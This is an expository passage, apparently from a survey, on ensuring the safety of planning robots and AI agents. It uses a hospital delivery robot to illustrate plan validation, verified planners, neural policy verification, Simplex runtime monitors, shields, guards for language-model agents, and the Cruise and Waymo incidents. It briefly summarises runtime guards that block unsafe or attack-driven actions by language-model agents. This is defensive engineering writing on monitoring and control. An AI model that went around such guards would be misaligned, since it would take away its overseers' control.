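Checking one plan is far easier than checking everything a domain model allows. A plan validator is a program that starts from the initial facts and steps through the plan's actions in order. At each step, it checks that the action's preconditions hold and then applies its effects. After the last action, it checks that the goal is true. A plan with 12 actions needs 12 such steps, even if the model has 10¹⁸ possible states.

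The antibiotic delivery to room 12 has four actions and is short enough to check by hand.

| Action | Preconditions to confirm | What is true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Drive from the charging point to the pharmacy | The robot is at the charging point; the way is open | The robot is at the pharmacy |
| Load the antibiotic | The robot and the antibiotic are at the pharmacy; the drawer is empty | The antibiotic is in the drawer |
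| Drive from the pharmacy to room 12 | The robot is at the pharmacy; the way is open | The robot is in room 12 |
| Unload the antibiotic | The robot is in room 12; the antibiotic is in the drawer | The antibiotic is in room 12; the drawer is empty |

Every precondition holds and the goal is true at the end, so the plan is valid. Suppose the hospital adds a safety property, "the robot unloads a medicine only in the room where its patient is". The ward has moved the patient to room 21 and recorded the move. Using this record, the validator rejects the plan at the fourth action. The robot may not change a destination itself, so it reports the conflict to the nurse. If the ward had not yet recorded the move, the validator would have accepted the plan.

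Real plans also contain actions that take time and overlap. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) describes a formally verified validator for such plans, using an example with two lifts and two passengers. Each action has conditions at its start and end, and may have one that must hold throughout, such as a lift door staying closed while the lift moves. The validator lists every moment at which an action starts or ends. At each moment, it checks the conditions, including those of actions still under way, and then applies the changes. It also rejects plans in which actions interfere at the same moment, for example when one closes a door that another requires to be open. A plan with twelve actions has at most 24 such moments to check, so the check remains short.

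People trust a validator because it should be much simpler than the planner, but planning languages are now complicated enough to weaken this argument. The best-known validator, VAL, which most planning competitions have used, is written in C++, and its input language is ambiguous about what counts as a correct plan. Abdulaziz and Koller therefore wrote a precise definition of a valid plan in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and proved that their own validator implements it. Their experiments indicate that the validator is fast enough for practical use. An engineer can then read the short definition instead of inspecting the validator's code, though somebody still has to judge whether the definition is right.

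Validators of this kind assume that every action succeeds. *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2025) accounts for failures in a vineyard where workers and robots share the jobs. An ordinary planner first finds a feasible plan. The method then adds each task's chance of success and the number of permitted retries, and a probabilistic model checker calculates whether the whole mission has at least a 95% chance of success. In the paper's data, a robot succeeds in identifying a vine 97% of the time. Three independent identifications would all succeed only 91% of the time without retries, but 99.7% of the time if each could be retried once.

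If a task fails or the requirements change, the system can choose another plan that it has already verified. Otherwise it recalculates the probabilities for the existing plan, and it plans from scratch only when neither option works. A hospital could use the same approach to estimate whether a medicine will arrive on time. The estimate would depend on success rates that engineers have to measure and that may change with the next update.

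Checking each plan suits a taskable system better than the other methods in this section. The check happens after the nurse sets the goal, so nobody has to foresee the goal. However, the plan is valid only for the facts at that moment. If cleaners close the corridor while the robot is on its way, the robot needs a new plan and a new check. Enforcing limits while the robot moves is a separate problem.

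### Proving that the planner is correct

A proof about the planner matters even if a validator checks every plan, because the validator cannot check a plan that the planner failed to find. If the planner wrongly reports that there is no way to room 12, the validator has no plan to check and the patient is left waiting.

Abdulaziz and Kurz (2020), in *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, verified the core of a planner that encodes whether a plan of at most h actions exists as a large logical formula and passes the formula to a general-purpose solver. If the solver finds values that make the formula true, the planner translates them into a plan. If not, it increases h and tries again.

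The proof has two main parts. Soundness means that any plan the program produces is valid for the given problem. Completeness means that if a plan of at most h actions exists, the formula has a solution. If the formula is unsolvable, then no such plan exists. This conclusion also depends on the solver being right that the formula is unsolvable, so it is safest to use a verified solver or one whose answers a verified program can check.

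Abdulaziz and Kurz used their verified program to test Madagascar, a leading unverified planner, and found that Madagascar sometimes wrongly claimed that no plan of a certain length existed. A validator alone would not have exposed this bug. However, the verified program was about ten times slower, and it does not support actions whose effects depend on circumstances, such as pressing a button that opens a door only if the fire alarm is off.

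Proofs of this kind need a lot of expert work. Abdulaziz and Kurz cite a report that for seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, proof size grew with the square of code size. On that basis, doubling a planner's code would quadruple the proof. Abdulaziz and Kurz kept their own project feasible by dividing the translation into small steps and verifying each one separately.

Alternatively, the planner can supply a certificate that no plan exists, which a simpler program then checks. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) extends this approach to plans whose actions take time. But if a widely held conjecture in computer science is true, some planning problems have no short certificates, so checking one could take as long as solving the problem.

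Verifying the hospital's planner would ensure that its plans are correct for the domain model and the stated goal, but the model might still not match the wards, and the nurse's order might still name the wrong room. Even a complete planner might not find a plan before the patient needs the drug.

### Verifying a learned policy

A policy that is a neural network has no preconditions to check. Engineers can instead try to prove something about its output for every input within a range. Consider a tiny, invented network that sets the robot's speed in metres per second from the distance d to the nearest person in metres:

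h₁ = max(0, d − 0.5), h₂ = max(0, d − 1.5), speed = 0.8h₁ − 0.8h₂.

Suppose the hospital requires a speed of at most 0.5 m/s whenever a person is within one metre. For every d from 0 to 1, h₁ lies between 0 and 0.5 and h₂ is 0, so the speed is at most 0.4 m/s. This short calculation shows that the requirement is met at all of the infinitely many distances in that range.

Larger ranges are harder to verify. For d from 0 to 3, h₁ can reach 2.5 and h₂ can be as low as 0, so the same method gives a limit of 2 m/s. The true maximum is 0.8 m/s, because h₁ and h₂ rise together once d passes 1.5 metres and the method doesn't account for this. A verification program can find the exact answer by splitting the range at 1.5 metres. Each "max" in a network may require such a split, so a network with 300 of them could require up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Practical tools avoid most of these cases, but the computation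 required can still rise steeply.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified properties of neural networks developed for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with five inputs and 300 ReLU units. Tools have since handled much larger networks. In 2022, VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification programs, included an image classifier with about 138 million weights. Network size alone is a poor guide to what can be proved, though, because the properties for such a classifier typically concern small changes to one photograph. A proof for all images of a hospital corridor would need a mathematical description of what those images can look like, which nobody has.

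A language-model planner is even harder to verify because it has far more weights than most networks in this field and takes sentences as input. Engineers can define a range such as "every distance up to one metre", but they can't set a comparable boundary around every way a nurse might ask for insulin.

Showing that the policy chooses a safe speed at one moment also does not show that the whole trip is safe, because each action changes the next input. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) addresses this by dividing the possible states into groups. For the hospital robot, the groups might be "person far away", "person near and robot slow", "person near and robot fast" and "collision". A solver works out whether the policy could ever choose an action that leads from one group to another. If no chain of such moves leads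 from the starting group to a collision, the policy is safe in the model. If a chain does exist, it may exist only because the groups are too coarse. The 2022 method required people to define the groups. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) added a procedure that automatically divides the groups further and repeats the check. The result still depends on the model of how people move, just as the cruise-control proof depended on the brakes.

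### Verifying again after a change

The proofs differ in what they survive. The table applies the four kinds of change to the hospital robot.

| Change | Check of the domain model | Check of a plan | Proof about the planner | Proof about a learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New task | Repeat if it covered only listed goals | Check the new plan | Stands | Stands for properties that do not depend on the task |
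| New surroundings | Correct the model and repeat | Repeat for unfinished plans | Stands | Stands if the proved range and the model still fit |
| Learning during use | Stands unless the robot learns part of the model | Check each plan made with the new data | Stands if the code is the same | Void if the weights change |
| Supplier update | Repeat if the model changes | Stands for an unchanged plan, if the facts and model are unchanged | Void if the planner's code changes, until someone verifies the change | Void if the weights change |

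In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), Diana Gordon studied agents whose plans changed as they learned. The plans were finite-state machines, which are diagrams of states and the permitted moves between them. Engineers verified a plan before use, and the system verified it again each time learning changed it. If a change broke a required property, the system repaired the plan. Since a full check after every change could make an agent too slow, Gordon looked for ways to avoid or shorten the check.

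Gordon proved that some learning steps can never break certain classes of property, so no new check is necessary. For example, if learning only removes moves from a plan, the agent cannot reach any state that was previously out of reach, and a property such as "the robot never enters an operating theatre" still holds. But removing moves can violate a requirement that something eventually happens, such as "every sample reaches the laboratory", because the robot may lose its only route. For learning steps not covered by such a proof, Gordon developed faster checks that examine only what the change could have affected.

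This approach suits the hospital robot's corridor times, which change how the planner ranks routes but do not add corridors to the map. A proof that no permitted route enters an operating theatre therefore holds for any set of times. A guarantee that samples arrive within 20 minutes does not, because wrong times could send the robot on a longer route.

Gordon's results are hard to apply to neural networks. A small change to the weights may alter the policy's action in many situations at once, and engineers cannot usually describe the change as removing options. They would have to verify the network again or restrict its outputs from outside. The results are therefore a good reason to confine learning to a part of the robot where engineers can prove in advance what that learning may affect.

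### Language models that propose plans for a checker

A language model can propose a plan that may be wrong, and a validator can then accept it or return the errors. This is appealing because the model can draw on wide knowledge and accept ordinary language, while safety depends on the validator, a small program that engineers can verify.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, report results for a loop in which a language model proposes plans and the validator VAL checks them. Within 15 rounds of corrections, the model solved 82% of problems about stacking blocks and 70% of problems about moving parcels. When researchers disguised the block problems by renaming the objects and actions, success fell to about 10%. Newer models solve many more planning problems unaided, so these figures are a poor guide to current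 ability. A sound validator still rejects invalid plans however good or bad the model is, and a weaker model only lengthens the wait for a valid plan.

The validator can check a plan only against a formal goal, and in a robot that accepts typed requests, the language model would probably write that goal too. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested this translation step by having GPT-4o turn written descriptions into formal planning problems. A planner could solve more than 80% of the resulting problems, but only about a third at best matched the descriptions. GPT-4o is now old and the share that match is likely to be higher today, but the gap shows that a translation can be wrong even when a planner can solve it.

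Suppose a nurse types "take the antibiotic to Mr Hill in 12, but keep out of the day room". The language model writes the goal "the antibiotic is in room 12" and drops the restriction. The planner finds a route through the day room, and a fully verified validator accepts the plan because it satisfies the goal as written. If 1% of requests are mistranslated, then at 100 deliveries a day about one plan a day will be based on a wrong translation, and better proofs about the planner will not reduce these errors.

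The robot could show the nurse its formal goal in plain words, such as "Antibiotic to room 12; no areas to avoid", and ask for confirmation. This would catch some errors if nurses read the message, but they may stop reading it after a few hundred correct ones. Letting nurses choose items and rooms from a menu removes most of the translation. Engineers should also write the safety rules that apply to every delivery and keep them outside the language model's control, so that a mistranslated request cannot delete them.

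### Whether anyone can specify safety for a general system

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of assurance to very capable AI systems. The approach requires a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable. A verifier must then produce a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the hospital, the world model, specification and verifier correspond to the domain model, the safety properties and the plan validator.

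Critics doubt that anyone could build a good enough world model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof concerns symbols, and that nobody has models of human bodies or societies precise enough to support strong guarantees about them. Even with a perfect model, engineers would need accurate data on the current state of the world. The hospital has this problem on a small scale when its patient list is out of date.

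Dalrymple and colleagues allow world models that represent their own uncertainty and guarantees that put an upper bound on the probability of harm, so the model need not be perfect. This is reasonable where engineers can measure the uncertainty, as they can for a robot's stopping distance or the delay before ward staff record a move. It is much less convincing for events missing from the model, because engineers cannot calculate a probability for them.

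Writing the specification is at least as difficult. A pharmacist and an engineer could probably agree on a useful list of properties for a robot that only delivers items, and they could add to it after each incident. The hospital really wants the robot to do no harm to patients, but no validator can check that until somebody defines harm using facts in the model. For an assistant that accepts any request, the definition would have to cover effects on people and property that its designers have never considered, whereas the cruise-control team needed only one inequality for each pair of cars.

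## Guarding an unverified planner while it runs

A robot's plan can pass every check at the pharmacy and become dangerous two minutes later, when a visitor steps out of a doorway. Runtime assurance addresses this problem with a simple, verified monitor that overrides the complex, unverified planner when the robot nears a safety limit and switches to a simple backup, such as braking. Engineers have to verify the monitor and the backup but not the planner, which may be a language model that nobody knows how to verify.

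### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about 20 years earlier. In the hospital robot, it would repeat four steps many times a second:

1. The planner proposes an action, such as driving on at 1.2 m/s.
2. The monitor works out every state the robot could reach if it did this until the next check.
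3. If the backup could keep the robot safe from all of those states, the switch passes the planner's action to the motors.
4. Otherwise the switch gives control to the backup, which brakes.

The design only works if the switch acts while the backup can still keep the system safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as admissible if it breaks no safety limit. An admissible state is recoverable if the backup, starting there, keeps the system in recoverable states from then on. A robot half a metre from a wall and moving towards it at 1.2 m/s is in an admissible state because it has not hit anything, but the state is not recoverable if the robot needs a metre to stop. Designers commonly shrink the set of recoverable states by a margin, based on how fast the state can change and the time between the monitor's checks, and have the system switch to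 the backup when it leaves the smaller set.

The proof does not depend on the planner, so it still holds when a monthly update replaces the planner or when the planner learns something new, provided the monitor, backup, sensors and brakes stay the same. For an adaptive system, this is a large advantage over most of the evidence in the earlier sections.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the monitor and the planner share a computer and that computer freezes, the robot gets no command to brake. The robot needs a separate processor for its monitor, or brakes that engage when the monitor's signal stops.

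A good backup may also be hard to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with checks during operation. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the general idea. The system computes the trajectory the backup would take, and if the latest one is unsafe, it can follow the last one that passed. In one of Mehmood and colleagues' case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

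Aviation has a published standard for runtime assurance and aircraft that use it in service. ASTM International first published F3269, its standard practice for bounding the behaviour of aircraft that contain complex functions, in 2017. The US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in 2014. Here the unverified controller is the pilot, who may have lost consciousness in a hard turn. A computer continually predicts the path of an automatic recovery, in which the aircraft rolls upright and pulls up, and compares that path with a terrain map. It takes over when waiting longer would bring the recovery too close to the ground. The Air Force credits the system with saving several pilots. These rescues are good evidence that runtime assurance works for a hazard as well defined as the ground, but they do not show how often the system intervened needlessly.

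### The robot's stopping rule

The hospital robot's monitor needs the robot's stopping distance, which is vt + v²/(2a) for speed v, reaction time t and deceleration a. The figures below are illustrative.

| Situation | Speed | Deceleration | Reaction distance (0.3 s) | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, level floor | 1.2 m/s | 1.0 m/s² | 0.36 m | 0.72 m | 1.08 m |
| Dry, 3% downhill | 1.2 m/s | about 0.7 m/s² | 0.36 m | 1.03 m | 1.39 m |
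| Wet, level floor | 1.2 m/s | 0.5 m/s² | 0.36 m | 1.44 m | 1.80 m |
| Wet, level floor, reduced speed | 0.9 m/s | 0.5 m/s² | 0.27 m | 0.81 m | 1.08 m |

If the engineers programmed the monitor to brake at 1.08 metres, the robot would still be moving at about 0.85 m/s when it reached the obstacle on a wet floor. The robot's operating conditions exclude wet floors, but that exclusion depends on the cleaners marking them. A hospital that does not trust this could limit the robot to 0.9 m/s everywhere, which would make the 1.08-metre rule safe on wet floors too.

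The downhill row is more worrying because the operating conditions permit a 3% slope. An engineer who measured braking only on a level floor would have set the limit 31 centimetres too short for a permitted downhill corridor. The limit also needs a margin for the distance the robot can travel between checks, which is 12 centimetres if the monitor checks ten times a second.

All of these figures are for an obstacle that stands still. On a dry, level floor the robot takes 1.5 seconds to stop, and a visitor walking towards it at 1.4 m/s covers 2.1 metres in that time, so the robot has to begin stopping 3.18 metres away. At half speed, which the operating conditions require during visiting hours, it needs only 1.62 metres. No rule about when to begin stopping helps if the visitor steps out of a doorway right in front of the robot, so the engineers also have to make it slow down near doorways.

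### Shields for learned policies

A shield is a guard that works on individual actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) shows how a program can compute one from a safety property and a simplified model of the surroundings. The program treats the problem as a game in which the surroundings may respond in any way the model allows, and the robot loses if the property ever fails. It finds every state from which the robot can guarantee that it never loses, and the shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the robot in those states.

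One example is a 100-litre water tank with a valve that lets in up to 2 litres a second. The tank must not overflow, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds each time it opens. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because six more litres could flow in before the valve can close and there may be no outflow. The 93-litre limit follows from the property and the model, and is not written into the specification.

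In this example, the hospital robot moves on a floor of eight squares, arranged in two rows, A and B, and four columns. Square B4 is a staircase. B3 is a steep ramp, and a robot that enters it rolls into B4 whatever it does. The floor is polished, so a robot that moves one square may slide a second square in the same direction unless a wall stops it. The robot can also wait.

The program starts by marking B4 as unsafe. It then looks for squares where every action could lead to an unsafe square. B3 is one, so the program marks it too. It finds no more, because the robot can always wait in the other six squares. Finally, it removes every action that might end in B3 or B4.

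| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row A | Wait, east, south | Wait, east, west, south | Wait, east, west | Wait, west |
| Row B | Wait, north | Wait, north, west | Ramp: keep out | Staircase |

In B1 the shield forbids moving east because the robot might slide on to the ramp, although it would usually stop safely in B2. If the engineer had left sliding out of the model, the shield would have permitted the move, and the robot would eventually have gone down the stairs even though the proof was correct for that model.

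Alshiekh and colleagues proved that such a shield prevents every violation if the surroundings behave as the model allows, and that it blocks no more actions than necessary. The proof does not apply once the surroundings depart from the model. The program counts any such departure as a win for the robot, because it has no basis for choosing an action there. Engineers can place the shield before the policy, so that the policy chooses from a list of safe actions, or after it, so that the shield replaces unsafe choices. A shield placed after the policy has to stay on when training ends, because the policy may never learn to avoid the actions that the shield replaces.

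Some shields accept a small risk instead of ruling out every failure. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that calculates the lowest achievable probability of disaster, such as sliding into lava on a slippery cliff, and lets the engineer choose a threshold. The software does this calculation once, before training, using a model it generates automatically from the simulated grid world. This makes it convenient for research. For a robot in a hospital corridor, there is no exact simulation from which to generate the model, so an engineer would have to estimate how often the robot slides.

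### Guards for language-model agents

For agents that act through software, engineers usually write rules that a program checks before each action. Bensalem and colleagues, whose 2026 position paper proposed the autonomy envelope described earlier, summarise results for three such systems. AgentSpec, a small language for writing these rules, prevented unsafe executions by coding agents in more than 90% of cases. Agent-C, which uses a logic solver to enforce rules about the order of actions, had no violations on retail and airline benchmarks. VeriGuard, which verifies rules in advance and then monitors the agent, reduced the success rate of attacks to nearly zero with little loss in completed tasks. For robots, they cite work in which a guard adjusts a language model's motion commands by the smallest amount that keeps them safe, without reducing the number of tasks completed.

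These impressive figures come from different benchmarks and mostly measure harmful actions. A hospital also needs to know how many harmless actions a guard blocks. If each delivery involves 20 actions, so that the robot takes 2,000 a day, a guard that wrongly blocks 1% of them will stop the robot needlessly 20 times a day. If the planner proposes a harmful action once every ten days and the guard catches 90% of these, there will be more than 200 false stops for every real one. Nurses would soon restart the robot without looking. VeriGuard's result suggests that the trade-off need not be this bad, though a completed task may still have required someone to intervene.

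A guard's speed also matters when the agent moves, and Bensalem and colleagues describe AgentSpec as computationally lightweight. If the robot is moving at 1.2 m/s, a guard that takes an extra 0.2 seconds adds 24 centimetres to its stopping distance, while a second language model that takes two seconds to review an action adds 2.4 metres. The hospital could use the slower reviewer before the robot leaves the pharmacy, but it needs a fast, simple guard to stop the robot in the corridor.

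### The three-layer proposal

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single guard can be enough, because the information needed to judge an action becomes available at different times. They propose three layers. The user layer checks the plan against the request, the user's authority and the rules before the robot has observed anything. The operational layer uses sensor data to decide whether the robot is within its operating conditions and how much it may do unsupervised. The functional layer monitors and corrects the robot's movements.

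In their example of a care robot, the user layer rejects a route that would take the robot through a bathroom with its cameras on. The functional layer makes the robot wait when a resident enters the corridor. If somebody has rearranged the furniture in a room, the functional layer reports this to the layers above, and the system makes a new plan.

Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities that each layer does its job. The probability that all of them do is then at least

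p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2,

even if their failures are related. If each layer works for 99% of deliveries, the bound is 97%, which would permit three unsafe deliveries a day at the hypothetical hospital. To guarantee fewer than one in 10,000 this way, with the risk divided equally, each layer may fail at most once in 30,000 deliveries. By the formula in the section on testing, demonstrating that for one layer takes about 90,000 deliveries without a failure, or 900 days. The estimates would also have to start again whenever the supplier replaced the language model, as Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge.

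Bensalem and colleagues argue for this architecture but do not test it. Nobody has measured the layers' probabilities, the example's numbers are illustrative, and the delay from checking three times is left to future work. There is no established way to estimate the probabilities for a language model, because each step depends on the previous ones. The benchmark evidence is suggestive at most. None of 16 agents scored above 60% on a safety benchmark, and they scored much lower on their actions (30.4%) than on what they wrote (68.4%). Bensalem and colleagues say these results are consistent with their argument but do not prove it.

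The claim that at least three layers are needed depends partly on how one counts. A single program that made all three checks at the right times would, in the paper's terms, count as three layers inside one component. The practical advice is sound either way. The hospital should check authority when the nurse places the order, the corridor when the robot can observe it, and the stopping distance continuously. But if one layer fails, the others cannot replace it, because each checks something different.

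### The Cruise collision

A guard can fail because its designers left out a property, because its model of the situation is wrong, or because it acts too late. All three problems contributed to a collision in San Francisco on October 2, 2023, involving a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary.

A human-driven Nissan struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the collision for Cruise, which filed the firm's report with the state regulator (Cruise, 2024). Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian, so the company had no earlier evidence from those miles of how its cars behaved after such a collision.

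*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from that report and a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The times below are relative to the car's first contact with the pedestrian.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
| −0.78 s | She enters the Cruise car's lane; braking now would avoid any contact |
| −0.25 s | The car issues braking and steering commands at 19.1 mph |
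| 0 s | The car hits her at 18.6 mph and records a side impact |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 s | The car begins to pull over |
| 5.8 s | A monitor registers wheel slip and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest |

The car braked about half a second too late to avoid her, but the greater failure came after it had stopped. Cruise explained in its recall filing that the software decided whether to pull over or stay put based on features of the collision, such as the location and apparent severity of the impact. The car had misidentified the collision as a side impact, so it chose to leave the traffic lane. That would have been a sensible backup after a side impact, but it was dangerous in the actual situation. Exponent found no hardware or software fault, which means the design itself was inadequate.

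The wheel-slip monitor probably prevented something worse, since the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. It responded to abnormal movement without identifying the cause or relying on the software's diagnosis of the collision. This is a good reason to give a guard its own source of information. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) likewise notes that redundant copies of a component can share a design fault, so engineers use different algorithms or sensors.

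Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports Exponent's finding that the car accurately detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian. But in Koopman's timeline, which draws on the same analysis, the car lost track of her two seconds before contact and recognised her only intermittently after that. Exponent's finding seems to apply to the period before the Nissan hit her.

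Koopman proposes the missing property, which is that after a collision, a car should know where everyone nearby is, including anyone who may be underneath, before it moves. He also thinks it should wait briefly for a remote operator. Operators connected to the Cruise car within about five seconds, but it was already moving. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, Cruise accepted that pulling over instead of remaining stationary could increase the risk of injury. According to NHTSA, the recall covered 950 vehicles.

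### The San Francisco power cut

Waiting for a person is safe only if somebody answers and the vehicle can wait where it is. On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they may proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road.

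Waymo told California's regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the area affected by the blackout at some point between noon and 11 p.m. A company representative said a "small number" of stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). But the city's dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's emergency services line, and in one case responders spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, recorded that at a later hearing the city and Waymo agreed the company relied too much on emergency crews to move its disabled cars.

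Stopping to ask is a cautious choice for one car at one dark junction. The guard failed because hundreds of cars had the same reason to ask at the same time, and some of the stopped cars also blocked one another. A safety analysis of one vehicle would have missed both problems, and a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society questions any approach that treats each vehicle as independent.

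Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during early deployment. It has since begun giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the backlog by removing some of the human checks, so its safety depends on the cars being right about those junctions. No single fallback would have been right for both companies, because Cruise's car moved when it should have stayed where it was and some of Waymo's cars did the opposite.

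The hospital robot could cause a similar backlog. Suppose a hospital has ten robots and one technician, who takes three minutes to deal with each stopped robot. If the robots stop at random a few times a day, few will wait long. If a network failure stops all ten at once, the last waits half an hour, perhaps blocking a lift that a surgical team needs. The hospital should therefore test the fallback with all the robots stopped at once, and staff should be able to push a robot aside without calling anyone.

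### When stopping is itself the failure

Stopping the robot is still unsafe if it is carrying urgent medicine, even if the corridor is clear and a technician responds quickly. The hypothetical hospital bars emergency deliveries, but a routine delivery can become urgent if the patient's condition worsens after it leaves the pharmacy.

Engineers could write "the medicine arrives within 30 minutes" as a safety property, because anyone can tell when the robot has broken it. But the monitor cannot enforce this property by braking the robot. It needs a backup that can still deliver the medicine, which in most hospitals would be a person.

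The Simplex condition then applies to time instead of distance, so the monitor must call for help while there is still time to deliver the dose before the 30-minute deadline. If a porter needs 12 minutes to reach the robot, open the drawer and walk to the patient, the monitor has to call the porter no later than 18 minutes after the order. If the robot is stuck in a lift, nobody can reach the drawer and the pharmacy has to prepare a second dose. If preparing and carrying that dose takes 20 minutes, the monitor must raise the alarm within 10 minutes of the order.

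This backup is much weaker than a brake. A porter may be busy, and no engineer can prove how quickly a pharmacy will respond at a shift change. The hospital can measure response times and add a margin, but there may be no time for one if the patient needs the drug within five minutes. A person should carry such a drug from the start.

A planner that recovers from trouble quickly would need the backup less often. *Robust AI Planning* (2025) treats the ability to continue a task safely as part of reliability. It notes that planning programs often need a lot of memory and processing power and may return no plan, which is a serious problem for a robot that has to find another route while it stands in a corridor. The paper proposes planners built for one kind of task and implemented directly in hardware, so that they can replan in real time. Such a planner would suit a robot that only makes deliveries,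 but not one that accepts any request. Neither robot could find a route if the only corridor were closed.

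## Finding out what the system can do now and telling the user

Before a nurse asks the hospital robot to make a delivery, she needs to know whether it can do so safely on her ward that day. A guard can stop the robot in a corridor, but it does not show her in advance whether the robot will manage the delivery. She cannot rely on the manual either, because it describes the robot as it left the factory. Since then, the manufacturer may have updated the software, the robot may have learned new corridor times, or a sensor may have failed.

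Srivastava treats this question as a design requirement in his 2021 paper on assistive AI. He uses the term "Level II assistive AI" for systems that make it easy for operators to learn how to use them safely.

Meeting that requirement takes capability assessment, which means finding out what tasks a system can do, under what conditions and with what side effects. Unlike a regression test, it should produce an up-to-date description that people can read before relying on the system.

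### Assessment by queries

*Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) opens with the example of a customer who wants a robot to deliver her groceries. She could ask a human courier whether he would carry refrigerated food in an ordinary bag, and she would worry if he said yes in summer. A robot may be unable to describe the preconditions and effects of its actions, in which case she could not question it this way.

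One solution is a separate program, the assessor, which needs very little from the robot. The assessor picks a starting state and a sequence of actions. The robot's software runs the sequence in a simulator and returns the number of steps the robot completed and the state at the end. From many such responses, the assessor builds a domain model of the robot, which describes the preconditions and effects of each action using facts the user has chosen, such as "the drawer is locked". Somebody has to supply those facts, a way to detect each one in the simulator, and the list of actions the robot accepts.

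Even a robot with only two actions and five facts to track has about 282 million possible models. An action may require a given fact to be true, require it to be false, or not depend on it. The action may then make the fact true, make it false, or leave it unchanged. That gives nine combinations for each action and fact, but an action that requires a fact to be true cannot also make it true, and the same goes for false, so seven remain. Two actions and five facts make ten pairs, which gives 7¹⁰ candidate models.

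To avoid going through these one at a time, the assessor starts with an empty model and adds one entry, such as whether loading requires the drawer to be empty, in each of its three possible versions. It then uses a planner to find an action sequence for which two versions predict different outcomes. The robot runs the sequence, and the assessor discards any version whose prediction doesn't match the robot's response, along with every complete model containing that version. Verma and colleagues proved that, if a model of this form can describe the robot, the process always ends and every remaining model behaves exactly as the robot does.

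On ten standard planning problems, the assessor needed from 17 queries (for a robot that carries balls between rooms) to 535 (for the card game Freecell). A problem about planetary rovers took 370 queries at an average of 5.1 milliseconds each, or about two seconds. These simulators were very simple. If a realistic simulation of the hospital took a minute per query, 370 queries would take just over six hours, which is acceptable for an overnight run but too slow if a nurse is waiting for the result.

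Verma and colleagues also compared their assessor with FAMA, a program that learns from recorded behaviour without choosing what to ask. FAMA sometimes reached a nearly correct model sooner, but its accuracy then went up and down as more records arrived, so an engineer would not know when to stop. This is a good reason to query the robot rather than only watch it work.

### A rover that needs a fuller battery

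A full assessment after every small update repeats a lot of work. *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) presents a method that starts from the old model of the agent and looks only for what has changed.

A battery-powered rover that collects rock samples illustrates the problem. Originally, the rover can take a sample if it is at the site, carries equipment for rock analysis, and has at least half its battery charge. After an update, it will take a sample only with a full battery. Mission planners who do not know this will keep sending it out half charged and struggle to collect enough samples.

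One query reveals the change. The rover starts at the site with its equipment and a half-charged battery, and the query contains one action, "take a sample". The old model predicts that the rover will complete this action. The updated rover does not complete it, and the state does not change, so the old model must be wrong about this action.

The assessor still has to work out what replaced the old rule. Suppose it also has a record of the updated rover taking a sample at the same site with the same equipment and a full battery. The table compares each of the three possible roles of a full battery with what happened.

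| Candidate rule | Prediction with a full battery | Prediction with a half-charged battery | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The battery must be full | Success | Failure | Keep |
| The battery must not be full | Failure | Success | Discard |
| It does not matter whether the battery is full | Success | Success | Discard |
| *What the rover did* | *Success* | *Failure* | |

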